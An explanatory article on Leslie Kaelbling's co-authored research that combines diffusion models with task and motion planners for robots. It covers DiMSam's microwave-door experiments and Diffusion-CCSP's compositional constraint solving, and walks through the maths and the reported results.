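# Leslie Kaelbling's work on diffusion models and compositional generative models for robot planning

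## Robot planning and diffusion models before 2023

Leslie Pack Kaelbling is a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies how machines can decide what to do when they have incomplete information about the world. Much of her work, often with her MIT colleague Tomás Lozano-Pérez, concerns robots carrying out long tasks among many objects. Since 2023 she has co-authored papers, led by Zhutian Yang, Xiaolin Fang and others, that use diffusion models for this kind of planning.

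Diffusion models, best known for producing images, start from random noise and remove it in many small steps until an image is left. In robotics, the same procedure can produce a grasp, a resting place for an object or a movement of the arm. In Kaelbling's co-authored work, a separate planner decides which actions to take and checks whether the proposed values are compatible. Planners and generative models both existed before the group combined them.

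### Task and motion planning

Suppose a robot arm has to pack two bowls from a table into a box, side by side. It needs an order of actions and exact numbers for where to hold each bowl, where to put it down, and how to move the arm. Task and motion planning (TAMP) chooses both. *Integrated Task and Motion Planning* (Garrett, Chitnis and colleagues, 2020), a survey that Kaelbling co-wrote, describes TAMP as a search over sequences of actions combined with a search over the values that make a sequence work.

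One possible sequence is to move to bowl A, pick it up, carry it to the box and put it down, then do the same with bowl B. Roboticists call this a plan skeleton, which specifies the actions and objects but leaves the continuous values to be found. Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling used the term in 2014, according to *Sampling-Based Methods for Factored Task and Motion Planning* (2018).

Yang, Mao and colleagues (2023) work through almost the same packing problem in *Compositional Diffusion-Based Continuous Constraint Solvers*. Each bowl the robot places has three unknowns. The grasp is the hand's position relative to the bowl, the pose is the bowl's final position and orientation, and the trajectory is the arm's path. Two bowls therefore give six unknowns, each consisting of several numbers. A pose in three-dimensional space, for example, takes six numbers, three for position and three for orientation.

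The values have to meet a set of constraints. Each bowl must end up inside the box, close to the other bowls but not overlapping them. The arm must be able to reach each bowl with the chosen grasp, and its path must not run into anything. This is hard because the constraints share unknowns. For example, a pose right against the wall of the box may suit the bowl but leave no room for the fingers that hold it.

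When a value fails, the planner backtracks and tries another pose or grasp. Sometimes no values work because the skeleton itself is wrong. If a jug already fills half the box, the robot has to lift out the jug first, which requires a different sequence of actions. Garrett and colleagues recount that Shakey, an early mobile robot, planned its actions before its movements and could not look for another sequence if the movements turned out to be impossible. Later planners can look for another sequence, but a planner that works by trying values usually cannot prove that a skeleton has no solution. It therefore has to divide the available time between trying new values for the old skeleton and trying new skeletons.

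### Samplers and the cost of rejection

A sampler is a procedure that proposes values meant to satisfy one constraint. One sampler might propose stable resting poses for a bowl, and another might propose grasps. Many samplers take values the planner already has and fill in the missing ones. For instance, given a grasp and a pose, an inverse kinematics solver calculates joint angles that put the hand in the right place, or reports that there are none.

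Some constraints need their own sampler. If a program picks poses at random in three-dimensional space, the chance that a bowl will rest exactly on the floor of the box is zero, so the sampler has to generate poses on that surface directly. For the remaining constraints, planners commonly use rejection sampling, which proposes values and discards those that violate a constraint. This is convenient because the planner only has to check whether the values satisfy each constraint. The main alternative, optimising all the values together, generally needs formulas with usable derivatives, which are hard to write for collisions.

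The price of this convenience rises quickly. Suppose that five constraints all bear on the pose of bowl A, that they are independent, and that each accepts one proposal in five. The share of proposals that pass all of them is

(1/5)⁵ = 1/3,125.

The planner then needs 3,125 proposals on average, and about 9,400 for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one good pose. A sixth constraint of the same kind raises the average to 15,625, while a sampler whose proposals always satisfy one of the five lowers it to 625. Real constraints are rarely independent. Two that favour the same poses require fewer proposals than this calculation suggests, and two that favour different poses require more. Still, a tightly packed box is much harder than a roomy one because the probabilities multiply.

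*PDDLStream* (Garrett, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2018) describes a general planner built around samplers. It adds "streams" to PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which is a standard notation for actions, their preconditions and their effects. A stream is a sampler together with a declaration of the inputs it needs and the facts its outputs satisfy. The planner uses only the declaration and treats the sampler's code as a black box.

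Calls to samplers can be slow, especially when they involve planning a motion, so the better PDDLStream algorithms postpone them. To move one block into a region, the planner first makes a plan with placeholders: move to some configuration, pick up the block with some grasp, carry it along some trajectory, and place it at some pose. It then works out which sampler calls would supply the real values. This plan needs six, for a grasp, a pose, two sets of joint angles and two trajectories, ordered so that each sampler's inputs are ready when it is called. If all six succeed, their results replace the placeholders and complete the plan. If the solver finds no joint angles for the pick, the planner stops before computing any trajectories and sets that combination aside until it runs out of other plans at the same level of search.

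A further version, called Adaptive, keeps old plans in a queue and is meant to spend as much time trying new values for them as searching for new plans. In one test, a simulated robot had to pack three to five blocks into a small region. Most attempts at this task fail the collision test even though the skeleton is fine. Adaptive, which keeps trying new values for the same skeleton, did better than the three other algorithms in the comparison.

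This approach assumes that somebody can write the samplers. In *DiMSam*, a planner that calls diffusion models for its motions, Fang, Garrett and colleagues (2023) explain when that assumption fails. When the robot has exact shapes for everything around it, engineers can write code that proposes grasps and placements and checks for collisions. Even then, pushing a microwave door open is difficult because the result depends on the contact between hand and door. If the robot has only a camera's partial view of an object it has never handled, the samplers for grasps and placements lack the geometry they need. The survey by Garrett and colleagues excludes such cases by assuming rigid parts of known shape and a completely known world.

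### Learned samplers before diffusion

PDDLStream does not depend on how a sampler works internally, so a learned model can replace a handwritten sampler. Kaelbling and her colleagues were learning samplers before they turned to diffusion models.

Kim, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2017), in *Guiding the search in continuous state-action spaces*, used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks in which one produces samples and the other learns to tell them from real examples. The examples came from a planner's past searches. Each successful search contains a few actions that led to the goal and many others that may or may not have been good. Kim and colleagues also trained on these other actions, weighting each by how likely they estimated it was to belong with the successful ones.

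In one of their tests, a robot packed five to eight objects into a tight bin and could not move an object once it had put it down, so a careless early placement near the front could block all later ones. Given five seconds per problem, the planner solved about half of the problems when it sampled positions uniformly and more than 70 percent when it used the learned sampler. With the weighting, 20 training episodes were enough to beat uniform sampling, while an ordinary GAN needed 50. Kim and colleagues learned a sampler rather than a complete policy, which maps each situation directly to an action, because a planner can reject a bad sample and draw another.

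*Learning compositional models of robot skills for task and motion planning* (Wang, Garrett, Kaelbling and colleagues, 2020) used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of its own predictions, to predict a score for pouring and scooping. The score could be, for example, the share of the liquid that lands in the bowl minus a required minimum. To limit the number of trials on a real robot, the method picked each new trial where the predicted score was close to zero, the border between success and failure, or where the uncertainty was large. During planning, PDDLStream received only the ways of pouring that the model rated as likely to succeed.

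Wang and colleagues also addressed the rejection problem directly. Successful pours fill only a small part of the range of possible settings, so uniform proposals nearly always miss. Their sampler instead searches near settings it has already found to be good. It also favours proposals that differ from earlier failures, since a pour that would otherwise work may be out of the arm's reach. They ran the whole system on a real two-armed robot.

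Both models dealt with short lists of numbers. The GAN proposed two-dimensional positions in the packing test, and the Gaussian process described a cup and a bowl by their approximate dimensions. Diffusion models looked attractive for much larger data, such as a whole arm trajectory or the point cloud from a depth camera.

### How a diffusion model works

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that the method could produce high-quality images, and their recipe carries over to poses and trajectories. Training starts with a real example, a randomly chosen step number and some random noise. The program mixes them:

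noisy value = *a* × original + *b* × noise, with *a*² + *b*² = 1.

At early steps, *a* is nearly 1 and the example is almost intact. By the last of the 1,000 steps that Ho and colleagues used, *a* is below 0.01 and practically only noise remains. A neural network receives the noisy value and the step number and is trained to output the noise with a small squared error.

If one coordinate of a bowl's position is 0.5 and the noise is −1, then at a step where *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.6, the noisy value is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.2. If the network outputs −1 for this input, the original can be recovered as (−0.2 + 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. Usually, many originals could have led to −0.2, and the output with the smallest expected error is an average over them. Removing all the noise at once would therefore give an average position, and the average of a good place to the left of an obstacle and a good place to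 the right may lie in the obstacle.

For this reason, the model generates samples gradually, starting from pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise, and the program subtracts a small part of it, rescales the result and, except at the last step, adds a little fresh noise. Over the steps, the value settles near one of the good places. A run with different noise may settle near another, which is useful if the planner has rejected the first.

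The same process can also be described using the score, which is the direction in which a candidate becomes more probable, or formally the gradient of the logarithm of the probability density. In *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) explain it as a nudge towards more likely regions. Getting the score from the predicted noise takes little extra computation, since the score of a noisy value equals the average noise divided by −*b*. In the example, a prediction of −1 gives a score of 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The score is positive, so the value −0.2 should rise. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) treats noise prediction and score as complementary descriptions of one method.

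Energy is a number assigned to a candidate solution, and it is lower for more probable solutions. Probability is usually defined as proportional to e^(−energy), so the score points in the direction in which energy falls most steeply. In the bowl example, energy is high for arrangements where the bowls overlap and low for those where they fit. Converting energies to probabilities requires summing e^(−energy) over every possible arrangement, which is seldom feasible, but the score does not depend on that sum. Multiplying probabilities also corresponds to adding energies, which Yang and colleagues used in Diffusion-CCSP (2023) to satisfy many constraints at once.

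The drawback of diffusion models is that they generate samples slowly, because each sample takes one pass through the network for every denoising step. A GAN needs only one pass per sample, which was one of the reasons Kim and colleagues gave for choosing it.

### Diffuser

*Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) proposed using one diffusion model for nearly all of the planning. Its system, Diffuser, represents a whole trajectory as a table, with a column for each moment and rows for the robot's state and action, and removes noise from all the columns together. Each denoising step uses only neighbouring moments, but many steps together make the whole trajectory consistent. The program sets a goal by fixing the first and last states and having the model fill in the rest. It pursues a reward by adding the reward's gradient at each denoising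 step.

Janner and colleagues argued against separating the learned model from the planner, because a powerful optimiser tends to exploit the model's mistakes and produce plans that work only in the model. When they used Diffuser merely to predict outcomes inside a conventional optimiser, the combination did no better than random. This is evidence against planners that rely on a learned model's predictions, but weaker evidence against a learned sampler whose proposals still have to pass separate tests for reach and collision.

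Diffuser learned to stack blocks from 10,000 demonstrations generated by PDDLStream. On a scale where 100 is perfect execution, it averaged 54.4 over three block-stacking tasks, while the better of two earlier learning methods averaged 8.1. It generated plans slowly, but in a separate test of simulated walking, starting from the previous plan cut the number of denoising steps to a tenth with little loss in performance. Kaelbling was not an author, but the paper's acknowledgements thank her and Lozano-Pérez for discussions, and Yilun Du, one of the two lead authors, later worked with both of them on Diffusion-CCSP.

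## DiMSam, 2023: a planner that calls diffusion models for its motions

Diffuser gave nearly all of the planning to one diffusion model. DiMSam keeps a separate planner and uses diffusion only for motions that are hard to program by hand. Fang and colleagues first posted the paper in June 2023 and revised it in October 2024. In its main tests, a simulated robot arm has to close a microwave door, sometimes after putting an object inside. The robot sees the microwave as a partial point cloud from one random viewpoint and has no model of its shape or hinge.

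PDDLStream searches for the sequence of actions and calls ordinary programs for inverse kinematics and arm paths. To plan how to push the door, it calls a diffusion model, which generates a series of gripper positions together with the door states they should produce. Small neural networks classify the door as open or closed and predict whether it would hit another object.

### One model, three samplers

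The planner must track the door, but the robot has no hinge angle to give it. Fang and colleagues therefore trained a neural network, called an encoder, to compress each point cloud into a vector of 256 numbers. The planner treats this vector much as it treats the pose of a bowl. A push changes the vector, and the next action can start from the new one.

The training data came from a simulator, where a script used the true shape of each door to push at right angles to its surface. With 10 microwave models, the script produced 101 valid trajectories, which the researchers cut into shorter segments. The script moved a gripper without an arm, so the diffusion model learned only where the gripper should go. The planner checks separately whether a particular arm can move the gripper there.

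The trained model can serve as three samplers, depending on which values the program fixes during denoising. If the first door state is fixed, the model proposes pushes and the states they lead to. If the last state is fixed, it proposes pushes that could have led there. If both are fixed, it proposes a push that connects them. The planner uses whichever sampler fits the values it already has.

Fang and colleagues tested the two-ended version on 100 trajectories by executing each proposed push in simulation and measuring how far the door ended from its target angle. The mean error was 0.094 radians, or about 5 degrees. A regression model, which outputs one answer directly, had a mean error of 0.127 radians, and an energy-based model, which learns the energy itself, had 0.191. The difference from regression could be chance, given standard errors of 0.009 and 0.021. But regression always returns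 the same push for the same input, so a planner that rejects that push can't get an alternative from the model.

### Classifier guidance

Often the goal doesn't specify an exact final state, only that the door be closed. The planner could use rejection sampling with the forward sampler, but DiMSam can instead steer the denoising with classifier guidance. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) used this technique to make an image model produce a chosen kind of object.

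At each denoising step, the model draws the next, slightly cleaner trajectory *x* from a normal distribution with mean *μ* and covariance *Σ*. Guidance moves the mean:

guided mean = *μ* + *Σg*, where *g* = ∇ log *p*(closed | *x*).

Here *p*(closed | *x*) is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the trajectory leaves the door closed, and *g* is the direction in which the logarithm of that probability rises fastest. The formula comes from multiplying the model's distribution by the classifier's probability, which adds their logarithms. The logarithm of a normal distribution is a quadratic curve, and if the denoising step is small, the logarithm of the classifier's probability is nearly a straight line. Adding a straight line to a quadratic moves its peak without changing its width, so the result is again a normal distribution, shifted by *Σg*.

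For simplicity, suppose a single angle describes the trajectory. If the model's mean is 0.60 radians, the variance is 0.04 and the log-probability of "closed" falls by 3 per radian, the guided mean is 0.60 + 0.04 × (−3) = 0.48. Repeating this adjustment over many steps leads to a closed door.

Dhariwal and Nichol found that the plain formula was often too weak for images. Multiplying the gradient by 10 made the pictures match the chosen class much better, but it reduced recall, a measure of variety, from 0.65 to 0.44. Variety matters to a planner too, because a guided push still has to pass the tests for reach and collision. DiMSam's formula does not include a multiplier of this kind.

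With guidance, the door reached the requested state in 94 percent of trials for "fully closed", 92 percent for "fully open", 90 percent for "half open" and 100 percent for "half closed". The "half closed" goal was broad, since any angle below 1.2 radians (69 degrees) counted. Fang and colleagues trained the classifiers separately from the diffusion model, so a new kind of goal needs only a new classifier. With the common alternative, classifier-free guidance, developers have to know all the conditions when they train the diffusion model.

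### The blocked door

In the simplest planning task, the door is open and an obstacle keeps it from closing. The planner first tries a one-step plan, pushing the door shut. The diffusion model proposes pushes, but the collision classifier rejects them because the door would hit the obstacle. PDDLStream then looks for a different plan skeleton and typically finds "move the obstacle, then push the door". No training example showed this sequence, but the planner can derive it from the rules that moving an object changes its position and that a push requires a clear path.

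The second task is to put an object in the microwave and close the door. Closing the door first would achieve half of the goal but block the other half, so the order matters. In the third task, the object is larger, so the door has to be fully open before the object goes in. The object may also block the door as it opens. Solutions take four actions, and with three kinds of action there are 81 possible sequences before the planner chooses any objects.

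Fang and colleagues ran each task 15 times. They set PDDLStream's Adaptive algorithm to a search-to-sampling ratio of 1 to 15, so most of the effort went into sampling values. The paper's execution success rates cover only the problems for which the planner found a plan. The last column below converts these rates to numbers of runs.

| Task | Sampling method | Plans found | Success when executed | Runs completed |
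|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | Rejection | 15 of 15 | 0.60 | 9 |
| Close | Guidance | 15 of 15 | 0.87 | 13 |
| Stow, then close | Rejection | 14 of 15 | 0.71 | 10 |
| Stow, then close | Guidance | 15 of 15 | 1.00 | 15 |
| Open, stow, then close | Guidance | 13 of 15 | 1.00 | 13 |

Guidance helped in both tasks where the researchers compared the two methods, although with only 15 runs, the difference in the first task could be luck. Some executions failed because the proposed push was too close to the hinge to move the door. The planner could not detect this mistake because, although it checks reach and collisions separately, its only information about how a door responds to a push comes from the diffusion model that proposed the push.

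The researchers also used the model, without retraining, on a real Franka arm to open and close a microwave. Reflective surfaces and the glass in the door left large gaps in the depth image. The gripper was too wide to fit behind the door, so they gave the robot a tool and changed only the inverse kinematics. These trials show that the transfer is possible, but the paper gives no success rate to measure its reliability.

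*Human2Any* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper co-written by Caelan Garrett of the DiMSam team, supports the case for steering over rejection. Its system uses diffusion models trained on human videos to predict how one object moves relative to another, such as a cup tipping towards a bowl. During denoising, the system keeps many unfinished candidates, estimates what each will become, scores them for reach and collisions, and continues mainly with copies of the better ones. This requires no gradient, so ordinary checking programs can do the scoring. In unfamiliar simulated layouts, steering succeeded in 71 percent of trials and rejection sampling in 55 percent. In familiar ones, the difference was only four percentage points, 63 percent against 59. On a real tabletop arm, the system completed 24 of 30 trials, but people supplied the plan skeleton, which DiMSam finds automatically.

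### Samplers that learn while the robot works

DiMSam's models finish training before the planner uses them. In *Embodied Lifelong Learning for Task and Motion Planning*, Mendez-Mendez, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2023) instead considered a home robot that keeps meeting new problems and retrains its samplers on the plans that worked. These samplers are also diffusion models, but they generate short lists of numbers that specify choices such as where to stand or how to hold an object.

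A sampler trained on completed plans learns which valid values also allow the later steps to succeed. In one two-dimensional example, a robot has to push a block upward. It can reach the block from several sides but can push it upward only from below. A sampler trained on all valid positions proposes all of those sides, while one trained on successful plans proposes standing below the block, so the planner doesn't have to rule out the other sides by trial and error.

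A new robot has little experience to learn from. A sampler trained only on cups may be more accurate than one trained on all objects, but it has fewer examples. Mendez-Mendez and colleagues train both kinds and choose between them for each proposal. Each sampler shares most of its network with a second model that predicts simple geometric facts, such as the distance from the robot's proposed position to the nearest edge of the object. The robot can calculate these facts exactly, so it can measure the errors in the predictions. Those errors indicate whether the network has seen enough similar cases for its proposal to be trusted.

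In the two-dimensional tests, each sampler's weight was the inverse of its error. If the general sampler has an error of 0.1 and the specialised one 0.3, their weights are 10 and 3.3, and the planner takes the general sampler's proposal three times out of four.

With 50 training problems, this mixture needed an average of 1,904 samples to solve a new problem. The general samplers needed 2,538, and the specialised ones needed 3,970, more than the 3,064 for uniform random sampling. After 50,000 training problems, all three learned methods needed between about 1,100 and 1,160. Mixing therefore helps mostly when there are few training problems, as there would be for a robot in a new home.

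The main test used 500 problems from each of five domains, one domain after another. The mixture was the only method to beat uniform sampling. The general sampler did badly even when the researchers retrained it on all past data, because it had adapted to the first objects, so it failed on new ones and collected no successful examples of them. The mixture was less prone to this because it included the uniform sampler as a third component. In BEHAVIOR, a benchmark of simulated household chores, the mixture had no uniform component and still improved on the handwritten samplers it started with.

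These experiments counted samples rather than measuring time, and a diffusion model is slow enough that generating a sample may sometimes take longer than the simulation it saves. The planner also needs an accurate simulator to test each sample, and Mendez-Mendez and colleagues had not yet tried the method on a physical robot.

### Generating the steps and the motion together

Both systems still need people to write down the available actions, with their preconditions and effects. In *Hybrid Diffusion for Simultaneous Symbolic and Continuous Planning* (2025), Høeg, Vaaler and colleagues, who include Yilun Du but not Kaelbling, criticise PDDLStream methods for the engineering this takes. Their model learns the steps from demonstrations and generates them together with the motion.

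The motion starts as noise, as in Diffuser. The steps start as a row of masked symbols, which the model gradually replaces with words such as "pick up", "A" and "slot 2". At every stage, one network receives both the unfinished motion and the unfinished steps, so it can use each when updating the other. During training, the researchers corrupt the steps and the motion by different amounts, so the network learns to complete either one from the other.

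On three simulated tasks, the hybrid model scored 79 percent on average, compared with 57 percent for Diffuser. The gap was largest for sorting blocks, 86 percent to 46, where the motion is long and one wrong decision spoils the rest. Treating the symbols as ordinary continuous numbers did not improve on Diffuser. On a real arm, with ten runs per task, the hybrid model scored 70 percent for sorting and 60 percent for using a hook to fetch blocks and stack them. People can also specify part of the plan; when the researchers asked for the red block on top, it was there in 93 percent of the completed stacks.

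In sorting problems with more blocks, the hybrid model did significantly better when the researchers gave it a correct list of steps than when it generated its own. This supports using a separate planner, because choosing the steps was one of the hybrid model's weak points and PDDLStream chooses them by search.

Scripts generated the demonstrations in that work, 200 for sorting and 4,000 for each of the other two simulated tasks. *Learning Task and Motion Plans from Real Demonstrations with Hybrid Flow Matching* (Redondo Garcia, Matoses Gimenez and Alonso-Mora, 2026) used only 109, which people recorded by steering a wheeled robot with an arm as it built towers of three cubes. In flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, the network predicts the velocity that carries noise towards a finished sample. To get more training examples, the researchers also trained on what remained of each demonstration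 after every action. The robot can therefore carry out one action, look again and make a new plan.

In scenes outside the training set, 76 percent of the generated plans were valid. Plans with four or fewer actions remaining were almost always valid, but only a third of those with 13 or more were. In a simplified simulation, the robot completed 40 percent of the towers when it followed its first plan to the end and 53 percent when it replanned after every action. A version that generated only motion did about as well, at 39 and 52 percent, because most failures were grasps or placements that missed by a few centimetres. The real robot succeeded on about 30 percent of short plans and 10 percent of long ones.

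Neither paper compares its model with a classical planner, and the tasks differ too much from DiMSam's to compare the success rates. DiMSam needed a handwritten description of each action, and in the tests it also received the shapes and positions of everything except the microwave. With that information, about a hundred examples of a single skill were enough for plans of up to four actions in orders that nobody had demonstrated. The hybrid models don't need these descriptions, and they produce a plan in a fixed number of network passes, whereas a search can continue for a long time. But they need demonstrations of whole tasks with every step labelled, and nothing guarantees that the steps they generate make sense.

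Redondo Garcia and colleagues wrote a symbolic model of their task but used it only to score the plans. A robot could use such a model to discard invalid plans and generate new ones, but this would require some of the engineering that the method was meant to avoid.

Mishra, He and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Diffusion with Guided Search for Long-Horizon Planning*, put the search inside the denoising instead. They join short pieces of motion from a diffusion model into a long plan. Averaging pieces that suit different routes can produce a plan that follows none of them, so their program develops many candidate plans at once and repeatedly drops those with improbable pieces. They report results equal to those of an "oracle" baseline on seven manipulation tasks. But the program scores each piece with the same diffusion model that generated it, so it can keep an impossible movement if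 the model wrongly assigns it a high probability.

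## Diffusion-CCSP, 2023: satisfying many constraints at once

DiMSam's classifier guidance combines two models, one that generates a push and one that recognises a closed door. Diffusion-CCSP combines as many models as a problem has constraints. CCSP stands for "continuous constraint satisfaction problem", the task of finding numbers that meet a set of conditions. Yang and colleagues presented the work at the Conference on Robot Learning in 2023, with Kaelbling as senior author.

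### The constraint graph

In the paper's example, a robot arm has to place bowl A in a box near bowl B, which stays where it is. The unknowns are A's grasp, A's final pose and the arm's trajectory. The shapes of the bowls and the box are given, as is B's pose.

A constraint graph links each unknown to the constraints it appears in. Three constraints restrict A's pose: the bowl must be inside the box, close to B and not overlapping B. Another constraint connects all the unknowns, because the trajectory must carry the bowl from its starting place to its final pose using the chosen grasp.

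The graph also makes models reusable. "Not overlapping" is one type of constraint that applies to every pair of objects, so a single network can handle all six pairs among four objects or all 15 among six. A problem with more objects, or with a new combination of familiar constraints, needs a new graph but no new training.

### Adding the energies

Diffusion-CCSP has one diffusion model for each type of constraint. In theory, each model gives equal probability to all arrangements that satisfy its constraint and none to the others. Multiplying the probabilities then rules out every arrangement that violates any constraint. Since energies add when probabilities multiply, the solver looks for an arrangement with a low total energy:

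*E* = *E*(inside box) + *E*(close to B) + *E*(no overlap) + *E*(trajectory).

If we leave out the trajectory, the other three energies might be 0.1, 0.1 and 6 where A overlaps B, a total of 6.2. Just beside B they might be 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5, a total of 1.2. The position beside B would then be e⁵, or about 148, times as probable, even though it satisfies the closeness constraint slightly less well.

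The network for "no overlap" takes the dimensions of both objects, their noisy poses and the step number, and outputs the noise in both poses. If one object must not move, the program ignores the half of the output for that object.

Each training example is a graph with a correct solution. The program adds noise to the solution, runs the matching network for every constraint and adds up the predictions. It then adjusts the networks to reduce

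loss = ‖*ε* − Σ *ε̂*(*c*)‖²,

where *ε* is the noise that the program added and *ε̂*(*c*) is the prediction for constraint *c*. The networks learn together, because it is their sum that has to match the noise. Yang and colleagues write that separate training is also possible, but they trained jointly because each solved problem already contains several constraints.

To solve a new problem, the program starts from random values and repeats the update

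*V*ₜ₋₁ = (*V*ₜ − *k*ₜ Σ *ε̂*(*c*)) / √*α*ₜ + *σ*ₜ*z*.

Here *V*ₜ contains all the unknown values at step *t*, *z* is fresh noise, and *k*ₜ, *α*ₜ and *σ*ₜ depend only on the step. Suppose *k*ₜ is 0.02, *α*ₜ is 0.99 and one coordinate of A's position is 0.40, a little to the right of B. If the predictions are −0.8 for "no overlap", 0.3 for "close to B" and 0.1 for "inside box", their sum is −0.4. Before adding the fresh noise, the new coordinate is (0.40 + 0.008)/0.995, or about 0.41. A has moved slightly away from B, and the networks make new predictions for its new position.

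The program that Yang and colleagues tested departs from this formula by averaging the outputs of all the constraints on each object, then using another small network to convert the average into a noise prediction. Averaging may help because an average does not grow with the number of constraints. The drawback is that each violated constraint has less effect on the average when there are more constraints. A triangle packed with three others has four constraints, one for the tray and one for each neighbour, so a violated constraint contributes a quarter of the average. With five others, it contributes only a sixth. The paper does not compare averaging with adding.

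### Why adding scores is inexact

Adding scores is exact for finished samples but not for noisy ones. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (Du, Durkan and colleagues, 2023) explains the error and how to correct it.

Suppose two models describe the same coordinate. One has the normal distribution N(0, 1), with mean 0 and variance 1, and the other has N(4, 1). Their product is N(2, 0.5). Adding noise of variance 1 to samples from the product gives N(2, 1.5), so the denoising should follow the score of that distribution. But each model has learned from its own noisy examples, which follow N(0, 2) and N(4, 2). The sum of their scores is

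−*x*/2 − (*x* − 4)/2 = −(*x* − 2),

which is the score of N(2, 1). The variance is 1 instead of 1.5. At *x* = 5, the added scores give −3 where the correct score is −2, so the pull towards the middle is too strong.

The added scores are still useful, because they are exactly right for N(2, 1). As the noise falls to zero, the distributions they describe change gradually into the correct product, N(2, 0.5). The remedy is to sample from each of them in turn, using Langevin steps, which follow the score and add some noise:

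new *x* = *x* + (*s*/2) × score + √*s* × *z*.

With a step size *s* of 0.2, a value of 5 moves to 4.7 plus fresh noise. After many such steps at the same noise level, the values have a mean of 2 and a variance of about 1.05, and smaller steps bring the variance closer to 1. The program then lowers the noise level and continues from the current values. Diffusion-CCSP takes ten Langevin steps at each level, which makes it much slower than ordinary denoising.

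Du and colleagues measured the benefit with an image model that had learned to place one object at a time. When they combined its predictions to place five objects, ordinary denoising put all five in the right positions in 57.4 percent of images. Adding Langevin steps raised this only to 60.2 percent with the same number of network passes. A more elaborate method, which also rejects some of its steps and needs a network that outputs the energy itself, reached 72.7 percent.

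Diffusion-CCSP should be less affected by this error on graphs like those in its training data, because training fits the combined prediction to the noise in complete solutions for those graphs, but not for larger ones. Yang and colleagues found that the Langevin version generally did better than ordinary denoising on unfamiliar problems.

### Four kinds of packing problem

Solving tens of thousands of packing problems to get training data would be slow, so the researchers generated the solutions first. Their program divides a box into regions and fits an object into each one, as Zewe (2023) explains in the MIT News article *New technique helps robots pack objects into a tight space*. The table shows the four tasks, with solving times from batches of 100 problems.

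| Task | Training problems | Objects in training | Seconds per problem, Langevin | Seconds per problem, ordinary denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles in a square tray | 30,000 | 2 to 4 | 0.10–0.12 | 0.01 |
| Rectangles with relations such as "left of" | 30,000 | 2 to 4 | 0.17–0.19 | 0.04 |
| Blocks stacked on a shelf | 24,000 | 5 to 7 | 0.15–0.19 | 0.01–0.02 |
| Household objects packed by a robot arm | 10,000 | 3 to 5 | 0.06–0.07 | 0.01 |

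The Langevin times of 0.06 to 0.19 seconds per problem are averages over a batch of 100, so the whole batch takes about 6 to 19 seconds. A robot with only one problem would wait longer than the average time, because the denoising steps have to run one after another, but it could use the batch to try 100 random starts.

A problem with six rectangles can have 45 constraints. In the stacking task, at least one block rests on several others, and the stack must be stable after every placement. The robot task uses 53 objects, 15 of which the arm can grasp only from the side. In this task, the diffusion models generate only the poses. The researchers prepared the grasps in advance, and a motion planner computes the trajectories. Because the training data contain only packings for which a planner had found grasps and paths, the models could learn to favour poses that the arm can reach.

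Yang and colleagues gave each method ten attempts at each problem. Their rejection-sampling baseline places one object at a time and gives up if 50 random positions all fail. It solved no stacking problems and almost none of the harder rectangle and robot problems.

Another baseline was StructDiffusion, which Liu, Du and colleagues published in 2023. It uses one network for the whole scene and accepts only one overall constraint, so the researchers could apply it only to the triangle and robot tasks. On the robot task, it did about as well as Diffusion-CCSP on the easier problems but worse on those with more objects. On the triangle task, it matched Diffusion-CCSP and generalised better to problems with more triangles than in training. Its network compares all the objects with one another, which may be enough when they only need to fit without overlapping. The case for separate models is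 stronger when the constraints change from problem to problem, as in the rectangle task, but the researchers could not test StructDiffusion there.

Repeated attempts account for part of Diffusion-CCSP's success. It solved 60 to 80 percent of the six-triangle problems within ten attempts. If all of these problems were equally hard, a success rate of only 9 to 15 percent per attempt would be enough for that result, since

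1 − (1 − 0.09)¹⁰ ≈ 0.61 and 1 − (1 − 0.15)¹⁰ ≈ 0.80.

The comparison also counts attempts, not time, and a random position takes far less computation to generate than a diffusion sample. Zewe writes that the method found solutions faster than other techniques, but the published times include only one competitor, StructDiffusion. StructDiffusion was slightly faster on triangles, at 0.08 seconds, and slightly slower in the robot task.

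*When Do Learned Diffusion Proposals Help Constraint Solving?* (Bui, Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairer control. The researchers solved systems of equations starting from either diffusion proposals or random points, with the same refinement and final check for both. When the equations linked neighbouring unknowns, the learned proposals did not do significantly better in any of five comparisons. Packing problems may be different, but Yang and colleagues did not run a comparable test, such as starting from random positions and pushing the objects apart with an ordinary optimiser.

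### The planner around the solver

Diffusion-CCSP needs the full constraint graph as input, so another program has to choose the actions. Yang and colleagues propose that a planner first find a plan skeleton and then derive the constraints from the goal and each action's preconditions. The graph depends on the order of the actions. For example, if the skeleton is "place A, then place B", the trajectory for A must avoid B's starting position, and the trajectory for B must avoid A's final position.

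The planner in the experiments was very simple. For stacking, it randomly chose the order of the blocks and which blocks would support which, called Diffusion-CCSP, and chose again if the call failed. On average, it needed 11.9 calls for four blocks and 33.3 for five. For packing with the robot arm, the average was 1.33 calls for two objects, 1.97 for three, 2.96 for four, 4.37 for five and 7.26 for six. The text of both the preprint and the proceedings version gives an average of 25 calls for stacking six blocks. That would be fewer than for five, and neither version's table has an entry for six.

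A failed call may mean that the solver missed a solution or that the chosen order had none, so the averages describe the whole system, not just the solver. Choosing better orders could reduce these averages. Yang's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Learning to Solve Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation Problems*, supervised by Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, also discusses a model that predicts whether a plan is feasible. Such a model could discard infeasible orders before the solver tries them. The preprint suggests generating the order and the poses together, as the later hybrid models do.

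### Known scenes and handwritten labels

In the three-dimensional tasks, the networks represent each object's shape by a box that encloses it, so they cannot represent the hollow of a bowl, where a spoon might fit. They also need the exact size and position of every object, whereas DiMSam works from a partial view of the microwave. For partly visible objects, Yang and colleagues suggest estimating the missing shape and planning again if the robot senses a collision, but they did not test this.

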